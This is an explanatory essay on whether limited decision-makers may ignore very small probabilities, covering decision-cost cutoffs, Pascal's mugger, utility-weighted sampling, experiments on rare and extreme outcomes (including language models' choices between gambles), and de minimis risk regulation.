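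Hiller uses two estimates from the philosopher John Broome for the harm these emissions do. Emitting 1,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes other people to lose half a year of life on the lower estimate and six or seven years on the higher one. Driving 100 million miles therefore causes them to lose about 17 years of life on the lower estimate and about 220 on the higher one.

Hiller judges that the harm from crashes is just above the lower estimate for emissions and well below the higher one. The comparison depends on how many years of life he counts for each traffic death, which he doesn't say. On the lower estimate, the two harms are equal if each person killed loses about 15 years. Many are young enough to lose more than that, so crashes probably do more harm than emissions. On the higher estimate, each would have to lose about 198 years, which nobody does, so emissions do more harm.

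These figures are rough. They leave out injuries from crashes, and they measure the average harm from a tonne of emissions instead of the difference one driver makes. The two can differ because if you buy less petrol, someone else may buy a little more. Hiller thinks the average is probably a fair guide, though he isn't sure how to adjust it.

Hiller concludes that drivers can't use the principle to excuse ignoring climate harm, because that harm is not clearly smaller than the danger from crashes. A drive can still be justified if its benefits outweigh its harms. He also suggests that people may be too quick to ignore the danger from crashes. If so, the first step of the argument for ignoring climate harm is wrong.

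Hiller needed several pages of research to compare the two harms, and he admits that a heuristic is supposed to spare people such calculations. But once one person has done the research, others can rely on a rough figure for the harm per mile. A more serious problem arises if the principle is used to defend a probability cutoff. The principle compares considerations by weight, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who reasonably ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a broken leg can't use the principle to justify ignoring the same chance of a nuclear war.

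### When is an outcome worth considering?

The time and effort of deciding sometimes justify ignoring probabilities below a cutoff, as a model of insurance shows. In *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), Kunreuther and Pauly ask why people often fail to insure against rare disasters, even on good terms. In their model, a person knows how much a disaster would cost them, but not how likely it is or what the insurance costs. They can ignore insurance, spend time finding out about it, or buy a policy from the first insurer they find. If the disaster seems unlikely enough, the expected benefit of finding out doesn't justify the time it takes, and it is rational not to bother. In *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), they describe the cost of discovering the true probability as a threshold that may stop people from buying insurance.

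A simpler formula illustrates the same idea, although it does not come from Kunreuther and Pauly or from the philosophers discussed here. Suppose an outcome would cause a loss L and has probability p, so the expected loss is p × L. Thinking about the outcome helps only if it changes what you do. Let q be the chance that it does, in the cases where the loss would otherwise happen, and let f be the share of the loss that you then avert. The expected benefit of thinking about the outcome is p × q × f × L. If the thinking costs c, it pays when

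p × q × f × L > c

Dividing both sides by q × f × L gives the cutoff:

p > c ÷ (q × f × L)

Suppose you are deciding whether to spend an hour finding out if your old boiler could kill someone. You value the hour at $50 and preventing a death at $10 million. If the boiler would otherwise kill someone, there is a one-in-20 chance (q) that an hour's research would lead you to act, and acting would reduce the danger by a fifth (f). So q × f is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the cutoff is $50 ÷ (0.01 × $10 million), or one in 2,000. If you think the chance of a death is lower than that, the hour is not worth spending.

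The cutoff depends heavily on how useful the research would be. If it would avert half of the expected loss instead of a hundredth, the cutoff would be one in 100,000. The formula also leaves out the cost of any precautions you take, including unnecessary ones after a false alarm. Including that cost would raise the cutoff.

The cutoff falls as the stakes rise. If the research still costs $50 and q × f is still 0.01, the cutoffs for different losses are:

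| Possible loss | Probability above which it is worth considering |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| $1 million | 1 in 200 |
| $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 200 million |

Limited time and attention therefore justify, at most, a fixed probability below which possibilities can be ignored within a group of similar decisions, not one cutoff for everyone and everything. The decisions must have about the same stakes, take about as much thought and offer about the same chance of doing something useful. Someone who often makes short car journeys could have one cutoff for the dangers of those journeys, but would have no reason to use it for the dangers of a nuclear power station.

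The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) makes a similar point. He allows that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about. But most people don't think it irrational for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people. With the figures from the boiler example, thinking about the risk is worth 10 cents if it could kill one person and $100,000 if it could kill a million.

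Even a tiny probability can matter if enough people face the risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world with 100 quintillion people. If each of them faced a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death, about 100 million would die.

Estimating the stakes also takes time, which is a fair argument for fixed cutoffs in everyday decisions, where the stakes rarely vary much. But a rough sense of the stakes is enough to avoid the largest mistakes, and it takes only a moment to see that a nuclear accident is worse than a broken window.

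High stakes alone don't make an outcome worth thinking about, because you may be unable to do anything about it. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a volcanic eruption that would cost the world $100 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If an hour's thought by an ordinary householder would reduce that expected loss by a billionth, the hour's thought is worth $1. The householder can reasonably spend the hour on something else, even if they care about everyone in the world equally.

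### Does this help against Pascal's mugger?

A cutoff based on decision costs gives only weak protection against Pascal's mugger. The same formula works for gains. Suppose it would take $50 worth of time to think seriously about the stranger's offer of $1 trillion, and q × f is again 0.01. The cutoff is then one in 200 million. If your first impression is that the chance he will pay is one in a billion, you can walk away without further thought. But if he raises the offer to $10 trillion, the cutoff falls to one in 2 billion, and the offer is worth considering if you find it no less believable than the first.

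Someone with a fixed cutoff doesn't have this problem, because they ignore the offer however large it becomes. A bounded utility function also gives some protection. If no outcome can be worth more to someone than $1 trillion is in this example, their cutoff never falls below one in 200 million. But this protection comes from the limit on how much an outcome can be worth to them, not from the time and attention that thinking takes.

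The formula also applies only before you do the thinking. Once you have spent the $50 and estimated a probability of one in a billion, ignoring it won't get your time back. Decision costs can justify not looking into an unlikely outcome, but they can't justify ignoring a probability you have already worked out and can easily use.

### Small risks that add up

Risks too small to consider individually may be worth considering together. Suppose a household faces 1,000 separate hazards, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. With the boiler figures, the expected loss from each hazard is $1,000, and an hour's thought would avert $10 of it. Since the hour costs $50, the household should ignore each hazard taken alone. Yet the chance that at least one kills someone is about 9.5%, and the total expected loss is $1 million.

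The household still should not have studied the hazards one by one, because that would cost $50,000 and avert only $10,000 of expected losses. But a $500 safety inspection that covered all 1,000 hazards and was just as effective would be well worth paying for. The cost of studying hazards adds up as the risks do, so grouping risks helps when one investigation or precaution deals with many of them.

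Kunreuther and Pauly recommend bundled insurance partly for this reason. A homeowner may not bother to look into separate policies for floods, earthquakes and storms, but may look into one that covers them all. Bundling doesn't always work. When American insurers began to sell a combined policy for tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail in the 1930s, few people bought it. Demand rose after a hurricane hit New England in 1938, and many banks then required the cover for a mortgage.

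Looking further ahead can have the same effect as bundling. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, but more than a 20% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Suppose such a flood would cost a homeowner $200,000, and an hour spent looking into it would avert 1% of the expected loss. The hour is worth $20 if it helps for only one year, but about $500 if it helps for 25. A homeowner who values their time at $50 an hour should ignore the flood in the first case and look into it in the second, although the annual risk is the same.

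Hiller makes a similar argument about habits. He cites an estimate that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by 11 minutes, which comes to about 56 days for every year of smoking 20 a day. A smoker who ignored the harm each time because it was only 11 minutes would never find a reason to stop. By the same reasoning, someone worried about the emissions from driving across the United States could ignore them by treating the trip as a series of short drives from one town to the next.

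He proposes considering such harms occasionally, when making larger plans. A person can think about emissions when choosing a car or deciding how far from work to live, and then ignore them on each journey. This takes little time or attention, and one decision can affect thousands of journeys.

Ignoring outcomes can also distort an estimate if most of them would shift it in the same direction. Adler describes an official who uses only theories that most experts accept. If the less popular theories generally imply that a chemical is more dangerous, leaving them out will make it look too safe. If some imply more danger and others less, the errors may roughly cancel out.

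Lundgren and Stefánsson think that limited time and attention cannot justify ignoring tiny probabilities, because the ignored risks can add up. To be sure that these risks are small in total, a decision-maker would have to look at the whole population over time, which no one with limited time and attention could do. So a cutoff either gives unacceptable results or, if applied properly, saves no time or attention.

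This objection is strongest if the decision-maker needs to know the exact total, but a rough upper limit may be enough. Suppose a regulator has ignored 200 chemicals because none gave anyone more than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Unless the chemicals are more dangerous in combination, they add at most 200 in a million, or one in 5,000, to anyone's risk. The regulator can work this out in seconds, decide whether the total is too high, and repeat the check as more chemicals arrive. But it can count only the risks that someone has noticed, and it may learn too late that two chemicals that are harmless alone are dangerous together.

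## Which rare events should a limited mind attend to?

A limited mind can judge whether an outcome is worth the effort of thinking about only after that outcome has come to mind. Cognitive scientists have studied which ways of bringing possibilities to mind lead to the best decisions. They concluded that a mind with little time does best if it thinks about extreme outcomes far more often than they happen, which makes it harder to justify ignoring outcomes because of their probability alone.

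### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis judges a way of thinking by its results after subtracting what the thinking costs. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, give a compact definition. Of all the heuristics a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

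Suppose comparing ten phone contracts would save you $100 and take three hours, while comparing the three best-known ones would save you $80 and take half an hour. If you value your time at $20 an hour, the long comparison leaves you $40 better off and the short one $70. An ideal agent, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, would compare all ten.

The definition applies to a procedure that someone uses in many situations, so a good procedure can give the wrong answer in some of them if the drawbacks of avoiding those mistakes would outweigh the benefits.

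### How a limited mind misses rare events

In one simple model, a person decides whether to do something by imagining a few ways it could turn out and averaging how good they are. Each outcome comes up in imagination as often as it would in reality. If the person imagines k outcomes, the chance that an event of probability p is not among them is

(1 − p)^k

because each imagined outcome has a chance of 1 − p of being something else. The table shows how often a person would miss events of different probabilities.

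| Probability of the event | 10 outcomes imagined | 1,000 imagined | 1 million imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

In this model, someone who imagines k outcomes will usually miss anything much less likely than one in k, which has a similar effect to ignoring events below a chosen cutoff, although nobody has chosen one. Thinking more reduces this rounding down, but noticing very rare events takes much more thinking. To have an even chance of noticing an event with probability p, a person must imagine about 0.69 ÷ p outcomes. At one per second, that takes about 12 minutes for a one-in-1,000 event, eight days for a one-in-a-million event and 22 years for a one-in-a-billion event.

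Random imagining also makes some people overreact. Suppose 100 people each imagine ten outcomes of a journey that has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a crash. About 99 of them never think of a crash. The other one thinks of it once in ten tries, so treats it as 10% likely. The average of their estimates is correct, but none of them is sensible. The model explains how people come to neglect rare events, but it doesn't show that they are wise to do so.

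### Imagining outcomes by their importance

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask which outcomes a person should imagine when there is time for only a few. They start with Russian roulette. A player has a five in six chance of a thrill worth 1 unit of utility and a one in six chance of death, worth minus 1 billion. Someone who imagines outcomes at random must imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of declining to play.

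Their next example is riding a motorcycle without a helmet. They suppose that the ride has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth minus 1 billion units, and that every other outcome is worth at most 1 unit, good or bad. The expected loss is about 1,000 units, so the ride is a bad idea. But a person would have to imagine almost 700,000 random outcomes to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster, so they would nearly always take the risk.

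Statisticians handle this kind of problem with importance sampling. They draw the outcomes that matter most more often than they would naturally occur, then give each of those draws less weight to compensate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this technique in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate probabilities of harmful output of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They sampled from an unsafe version of the language model and then corrected for the difference.

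Lieder and colleagues derive the version that makes estimates of expected utility vary as little as possible. The agent should imagine an outcome o with a frequency proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is the utility it would add or take away, and ū is the expected gain from the action as a whole. They call a practical approximation to this utility-weighted sampling. When ū is close to zero, the frequency depends simply on probability multiplied by stakes. In the motorcycle example, the disaster has a weight of one millionth of 1 billion, or 1,000, and everything else together has a weight of at most 1. The first outcome that comes to mind is then the disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

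The same rule can be applied to Pascal's mugger, if dollars measure utility. The $1 trillion has a weight of $1,000 (one billionth of $1 trillion), and losing the $10 has a weight of almost exactly $10. On average, 100 of every 101 imagined outcomes will be the payout. The agent then makes up for this by dividing each outcome's influence by its size:

estimate = (number of gains − number of losses) ÷ (sum of 1/|u| over all imagined outcomes)

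With 100 payouts and one loss, this is 99 ÷ 0.1, or $990, which is the offer's true expected value. A person who imagined 101 outcomes at random would almost certainly never think of the payout. Utility-weighted sampling therefore gives no protection against the mugger, because it is a quick way to reach the same answer as expected value, which is to pay.

High stakes don't always dominate. Suppose the motorcyclist is carrying urgent medicine, so the ride is worth 10,000 units if all goes well. The disaster still has a weight of 1,000, but the successful delivery now has a weight of 10,000, so the disaster comes to mind only about 9% of the time. The rider usually sets off, which is the right decision.

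With few samples, the method overestimates extreme outcomes. Someone who imagines a single outcome of Russian roulette will almost certainly imagine death and value the game at minus 1 billion, when its expected value is about minus 167 million. Refusing to play is still the right decision. Lieder and colleagues think this kind of bias is worth accepting because the estimates vary much less from one occasion to the next. But the bias can also lead to bad decisions. In their simulations, decision-makers using the method buy a $2 lottery ticket with an expected value of $1 almost half the time, because they so easily imagine winning the jackpot.

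The exact rule is also circular, because it requires ū, the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average result of similar past decisions instead, or zero if there are none. They also suggest that a brain could follow the rule without doing any calculation if surprisingly good or bad experiences leave stronger memories and so come to mind more often than ordinary ones. That could work for car crashes and lottery wins, but not for a disaster that nobody has lived through, because there are no memories of it.

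### When there is time for only a few thoughts

Lieder and colleagues derive their rule by minimising only how much an estimate varies from one occasion to the next, not how far it is biased in one direction. This is reasonable with many samples, because ten times as many samples reduce the error from variation (the variance) tenfold and the error from bias (its square) a hundredfold. But the rule is meant for people who can imagine only a few outcomes, and for them the bias may matter too.

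Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, take both errors into account. If d is the distance |u(o) − ū| and s is the number of outcomes the agent has time to imagine, their rule makes the frequency proportional to

p(o) × d × √(1 + 1/(d√s))

The square root is the only difference from the earlier rule. It is almost exactly 1 when d is large, so extreme outcomes keep their earlier weight, but it is larger when d is small, so ordinary outcomes get more weight. For someone with time for only one thought, an outcome at a distance of 1 gets about 1.4 times its earlier weight, and one at a distance of 0.01 gets about ten times. As s grows, the two rules converge.

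The correction barely helps someone who wants to ignore improbable disasters. If all the ordinary outcomes of the motorcycle ride are each at a distance of 1, the correction raises their combined weight from about 1 to about 1.4, compared with 1,000 for the disaster. The new rule may also not be the best for very small samples, because Nobandegani and colleagues minimise an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself.

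### What people remember

To see whether people think in this way, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, from headaches to murder. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and also rated how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, the researchers found that participants tended to overestimate extreme events more. The rank correlation between extremity and overestimation was 0.46, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Participants overestimated the number of murders by a factor of 159, but underestimated by about half the number of people who had moved home.

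The extreme events on the list were mostly rare as well, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. An experiment by Christopher Madan and colleagues, which Lieder and colleagues also analyse, avoids this problem because its extreme outcomes were not rare. Participants repeatedly chose between doors on a screen. A safe door always gave 20 points, and a risky door gave either 40 points or nothing, with equal chances. Two more doors took points away in the same amounts and with the same chances. When asked what a risky door led to, most people thought of the 40 first. They also judged the 40-point loss to be more frequent than no loss.

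Utility-weighted sampling predicts these results, but other theories might too. Lieder and colleagues admit that they have no independent measure of how much time or effort a person needs to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little, a resource-rational person would imagine many more outcomes and be much less biased than people are. Their results show only that the bias could be a sensible use of limited time.

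### When an event is both rare and extreme

Rarity and extremity pull in opposite directions. When people learn from experience, they tend to choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are, which psychologists call underweighting. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested both effects together on 250 students, nine of whom they later excluded. The students chose between doors in six blocks of 48 decisions, and after each choice they saw what both doors had paid. One group faced rare outcomes that were also the largest gains and losses in the game. For the other group, the rare outcome was always zero. The sure option and the gamble always had the same expected value. In the second half of the experiment, the students chose the gamble this often:

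| Rare outcome | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +4 | 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | 24.4% |
| Large loss | −4 | 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | 79.1% |
| Missing a gain | +36 | 10% chance of 0, otherwise +40 | 91.3% |
| Escaping a loss | −36 | 10% chance of 0, otherwise −40 | 6.7% |

In all four cases, the students chose as if they were underweighting the rare outcome. They mostly turned down the rare large gain and risked the rare large loss. Rarity affected their choices much more than extremity did, but they underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were extreme. They took the gamble with a rare bad result 12.2 percentage points less often when that result was a large loss than when it was zero. They took the gamble with a rare good result 17.7 points more often when that result was a large gain.

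Both comparisons set gains against losses, so a general liking for gambles that involve gains could produce the same pattern. An earlier experiment by Elliot Ludvig and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. Even when the outcomes in the game were all gains or all losses, people gambled more when the gamble's better result was extreme than when its worse result was extreme.

Mason and colleagues reproduced the main pattern by assuming that people recall three past outcomes at random and choose whichever option did better on average. By the formula above, someone who does this misses a 10% event 73% of the time. The match improved when the researchers made extreme outcomes slightly more likely to be recalled. So people appear to direct some of their attention towards extreme outcomes, but much less than they would if they used utility-weighted sampling.

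People usually give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about a gamble instead of learning about it from experience. This finding is more relevant to Pascal's mugger, because his victim hears a description of the prize and has never seen him pay.

Studies outside the laboratory also find both kinds of error. According to the review *High impact low probability events*, people often neglect such events because they have never considered them, then overestimate the risk after a catastrophe. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* describes a Swiss study in which people generally overweighted flood risk, and a Dutch study in which some underweighted it. Floods are very unlikely in the Netherlands, so the Dutch result may be explained by a "threshold level of concern", below which people stop paying attention to a risk. Even if people do use such a cutoff, that doesn't show that it leads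 to good decisions.

### Language models that learn from experience

Some AI systems have neglected rare events even more than people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options for 100 rounds. In one task, the first option always gave 0 points. The second added 1 point 90% of the time and subtracted 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. People chose the second option 71% of the time. The models chose it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the history of earlier rounds.

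The models mostly picked whichever option had done better in the previous round, even when every prompt included the full history, from which they could have worked out the averages. Choosing by the last result alone relies on a sample of one, which misses a 10% event 90% of the time.

This varies between language models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff, whether they read the probabilities or saw a list of past results. Lists made their choices somewhat less consistent with expected payoff, and models built mainly for conversation were much less consistent. This fits the idea that more calculation leads to less neglect, but the study used only three basic pairs of gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues,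 2026) found that newer models are more likely to maximise expected value, but it tested only 50/50 bets and left very low probabilities for later research.

### Does limited attention support a cutoff?

These experiments all used probabilities far higher than those in Pascal's mugging. A "rare" event in the laboratory usually has a probability of 10%, which is 100 million times the mugger's one in a billion. Mason and colleagues' students saw rare outcomes around 30 times each, whereas nobody learns about one-in-a-billion events by watching them happen. The stakes were also tiny. The experiments can show how attention works when an event is uncommon, but not how people would or should respond to a minute chance of an enormous outcome.

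The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the size of the probabilities, and it counts against ignoring outcomes by probability alone. Suppose a hospital manager has time to think about either a one-in-100 chance of losing $10,000 worth of supplies or a one-in-100,000 chance of a fire that would do $1 billion of damage, but not both. The expected losses are $100 and $10,000. With a cutoff of one in 1,000, the manager would think about the supplies and ignore the fire. If the manager can do as much about either risk, this wastes time that would be better spent on the fire, and the mistake matters more when time is shorter.

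A defender of cutoffs can reply that the manager knows both the probabilities and the stakes. Real people have to guess them, and their guesses are often least reliable when the stakes are largest. People who direct their attention by stakes may therefore give much of it to prizes that strangers have made up.

This is a serious reason for a cutoff, but it is based on the imprecision of the evidence, which Rethink Priorities emphasises, and not on the time that thinking takes. Where people can estimate probabilities reasonably well, limited attention is a reason to ignore outcomes whose probability and stakes together make them unimportant, but not to ignore outcomes simply because they are improbable.

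## Can a limited agent tell whether its own cutoff is a good one?

A shortcut is worth using only if the work it saves outweighs the mistakes it causes, whether it sorts outcomes by probability alone or by probability and stakes together. But to find out how bad the mistakes are, you seem to need the full calculation you were trying to avoid.

### The regress

Adler finds this problem at two points in an official's work. First, she has to choose a simplified description of the world, because nobody can consider every possible history of the universe. Suppose she could use a description with three theories of a chemical's toxicity or one with four. She should use whichever leads to higher expected welfare, taking into account the resources needed to use it. But to work that out she already needs some description of the world, and then she has to justify choosing that one.

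She faces the same problem when she has settled on a description and wonders whether to save time with a cutoff. Suppose a full analysis of the chemical costs $1 million. To compare the two methods, she has to know which policy each would lead her to choose, but she can learn what the full analysis would recommend only by spending the $1 million to do it. Adler imagines giving her an adviser with unlimited reasoning power who will tell her only whether she should do the full analysis. The adviser should calculate everything, because calculating takes him no time or effort. If she tried to do the same, she would use up the time she wanted to save.

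Economists' standard method for deciding whether information is worth getting is value-of-information analysis. You list the possible results of a study and work out the best choice after each one. You average the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is, and compare the average with the value of choosing now. This works well when experiments are expensive and calculation takes little effort. Adler points out that it doesn't help when the effort of calculating is the problem. Suppose the official has five possible policies and must evaluate each under 60 combinations of circumstances, which makes 300 evaluations. To assess a study with three possible results, she needs 300 evaluations for each result and another 300 for the option of doing no study, or 1,200 in all.

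This is why Adler thinks nobody can yet tell which cutoffs are justified. The American rules he described in 2007 varied widely. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter limits on a cancer-causing pollutant that gave the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. The workplace safety agency did not regulate a carcinogen if a worker's lifetime risk was well below one in 1,000. For food additives that don't cause cancer, the Food and Drug Administration took the highest dose that had shown no harm in animals and typically divided it by 100. Toxicologists whom Adler quotes call this factor "merely an accepted stopping point".

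His argument is less damaging if the official needs only a rough idea of how often a full analysis changes a decision. Suppose she thinks the analysis has a one-in-ten chance of changing her policy, and that the new policy would be worth $5 million more on average. The analysis is then worth $500,000 and costs $1 million, so she can conclude, without knowing what it would recommend, that she should skip it.

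But the one-in-ten chance and the $5 million are guesses. If she tries to justify them, she needs another estimate of whether the extra checking is worthwhile, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a paper on reasoning with limited resources, calls this "Hamlet's problem". It accepts that the highest level of reasoning won't be optimal, because "at some level, one has to take one's chances". An official who stops there may still have sensible grounds for her cutoff, although she can't prove it is the best one.

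### Good rules that lead to bad choices

Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) discusses the regress together with a puzzle he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Suppose you need a hotel room for a conference and decide to book the first one you find that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to avoid spending all day on the choice. But it could lead you to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for $149. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to explain such cases without this paradox.

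He illustrates the regress with retirement savings. You have to decide how much to save, how to make that decision, and how to choose a method for making it. If you can't act rationally until you have solved every problem in this series, you may never act rationally.

Herbert Simon called behaviour rational, in one sense, when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, your hotel booking was rational if you chose the hotel by a sensible method. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. It may have been reasonable for them to trust their quick reasoning, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort, but both the reasoning and the answer are still wrong.

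Another solution is that a rational choice only has to be good enough. Thorstad thinks this excuses too much. It would allow someone selling a house to turn down a higher price that involved no extra delay or risk, because the lower price was satisfactory. It also doesn't stop the regress, since the seller still has to decide what counts as satisfactory.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by whether the person did the best thing available at that level. Your way of choosing a hotel can be the best one, once you count the time it saves, even if the booking was a mistake. In his more serious example, a mother is so busy keeping her family fed and housed that she doesn't think through the long-term cost of a loan. She can't repay it, and the family is evicted. She directed her attention sensibly, but her family can still blame her for taking the loan.

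Adler's official refused to build a drain because the chance of a flood was below her cutoff, even though every resident wanted it. If expected welfare is the right standard, her decision was wrong even if no better rule was available to her. The residents can reasonably complain about the decision without asking her to give up the rule.

Thorstad thinks that people usually face only the first few problems in the regress, because they can't really choose how to choose how to choose. Each problem they do face has its own best answer, whether or not they solve the next one up. They often manage their thinking without calculating, for example by noticing that an answer feels wrong.

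This answers the worry that a cutoff can't be rational until someone has justified it at every level. But Adler already accepts that some cutoffs are probably justified. He objects that officials can't identify them, and Thorstad's standard doesn't solve that problem. The best procedure is the one with the highest expected utility, and an official who tries to identify that procedure will face the same difficulty.

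An official's sense of whether she has made a mistake is unlikely to help her much either. People take longer over puzzles like the bat and ball, and feel less sure of their answers, than they do with similar puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer. But they have had years of practice with small sums. An official who has never seen a one-in-a-million disaster has had no such practice, so feeling that her cutoff is right is little evidence that it is.

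### Local and global cutoffs

Even if an official could find a good cutoff, she would still have to decide which group of people to apply it to. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a sensible cutoff must depend on the size of the group. A community of 100 people might ignore a one-in-10,000 risk of death to each member, but the world could not ignore the same risk to each person.

Suppose a country allows decision-makers to ignore a risk of death below one in a million if no more than 50,000 people face it. The country has 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each. A new food additive gives every resident a one-in-2-million risk of death. Each town council may ignore the risk, because it is below the cutoff and only 10,000 people in the town face it. The national regulator may not ignore it, because 10 million people face it. The additive will kill five people on average, and the chance that it kills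 at least one is over 99%.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think a practically certain death can't be negligible, so the towns have ignored something they shouldn't have. Their dilemma is that applying a cutoff locally allows this mistake, while applying it globally requires information about future chemicals that no regulator has. If decision-makers may choose either approach, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same additive.

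The objection is to ignoring the five deaths. The country might still consider them and decide that the additive's benefits are worth it, just as patients accept medicines with common side effects. Basing the cutoff on expected harm instead of probability doesn't help, because each town's 0.005 expected deaths look negligible even though the country can expect five.

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended ignoring sufficiently small risks as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They noted that the debate had mostly relied on probability-based frameworks, and also considered approaches based on uncertainty. One could apply such an approach by ignoring a risk only when there is strong evidence that its probability is low.

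The critics replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022), accepting that parts of their argument needed clarifying. Their original paper had already considered cutoffs that vary with the strength of the evidence, and argued that the same dilemma arises at every level of uncertainty. Strong evidence about one small risk is not evidence about the total, so even if the towns know for certain that the additive's risk is one in 2 million, each of them can ignore it and about five people will still die.

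But Lundgren and Stefánsson raise theoretical problems and don't examine how risk analysts work. A cutoff could still be useful in practice if someone limits the total risk being ignored. As the earlier example of 200 chemicals showed, a rough upper limit on the total can be enough, and a national regulator can build that limit into its cutoff. Suppose it wants no more than one expected death from all the additives it ignores in a decade, and it expects at most 50 new additives, each eaten by at most 10 million people. It can then ignore an additive if the risk to each person is below 1 ÷ (50 × 10 million), or one in 500 million.

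Town councils could use this cutoff without knowing anything about the rest of the country. The regulator would still have to guess how many additives are coming, but it could guess high and revise the cutoff later. So the dilemma doesn't rule out every local cutoff, but someone has to set the cutoff with the whole country in mind. Doing so may push it so low that toxicologists can't tell which additives fall below it.

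### Choosing one rule for many decisions

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) studies how people avoid weighing each choice as it comes. A person makes a second-order decision when they pick a strategy for this in advance, such as always paying cash for bills under $50. People need such strategies because, in the paper's words, "cost-benefit analysis may fail cost-benefit analysis".

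A rule takes a lot of thought to set up and very little to use, so it makes most sense for someone who faces many similar decisions. This weakens Adler's objection, which is strongest for a single decision. Suppose an agency's cutoff puts 600 chemicals below the line, and a full analysis costs $1 million per chemical. Analysing all 600 would cost $600 million, but the agency could fully analyse a random sample of 50 for $50 million. If the cutoff led to the right policy for all 50, it is probably wrong for fewer than 6% of the 600. If the error rate were higher, a sample of 50 would include at least one mistake more than 95% of the time.

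The agency can therefore learn how often its cutoff fails without doing every calculation, but it learns much less about the worst failures. If just one of the 600 chemicals would cause a catastrophe, there is about an 8% chance that it is in the sample. The full analyses also rely on simplified models, so they may miss the same things that the cutoff does.

Sunstein (2023), in a later essay also called *Second-Order Decisions*, recommends choosing the strategy that minimises the sum of decision costs and the costs of error. He doesn't think this calculation is simple, because decision costs include anxiety, boredom and guilt as well as time and money, and no single scale measures them all. An agency could therefore know its cutoff's error rate and still have to judge whether the cutoff was worth using.

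Even a good rule gives bad results in some cases. A strict ban on dogs in restaurants, for example, would keep out a police dog looking for a bomb. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe a softer alternative called a presumption, which people follow unless someone gives them a strong enough reason not to. An agency could presume that risks below one in a million are negligible unless there is good evidence that the stakes are unusually high or that many such risks are adding up. It could then act without first checking whether each case was an exception.

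A presumption handles the nuclear engineer's one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people better than a fixed cutoff does. But Pascal's mugger will also say that the stakes are unusually high. The agency therefore has to ask for evidence of the stakes, or anyone could get past the presumption by describing a large enough disaster. Martin Smith's tie-break is a less demanding exception. It brings ignored risks back into the calculation when two options are otherwise equal. He points out that ties are unusual, so they would rarely create extra work.

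Adler doubts that a fixed cutoff makes officials easier to supervise. Checking whether a car is going faster than 55 miles per hour is simple, but checking whether a chemical's risk is above one in a million requires a risk assessment, and experts often disagree about those. An official who wanted to avoid regulating a chemical could choose assumptions that put its estimated risk just below the cutoff.

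### Screening and delegation

An agency that screens risks cheaply before analysing them fully can soon tell how much money it is saving. After 20 chemicals, it knows roughly what share fall below the cutoff and skip full analysis. But it doesn't learn how many it screens out by mistake, because it never fully analyses those chemicals. Unless it spends some of the savings on fully analysing a random sample of them, the screening will look like a success whether or not the cutoff is good.

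People can also leave the decision to someone else. Sunstein thinks this makes sense when you have a particular problem with taking responsibility and can find a suitable delegate "with sufficient time and expertise". Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration exist partly because legislators wanted to avoid making such judgements.

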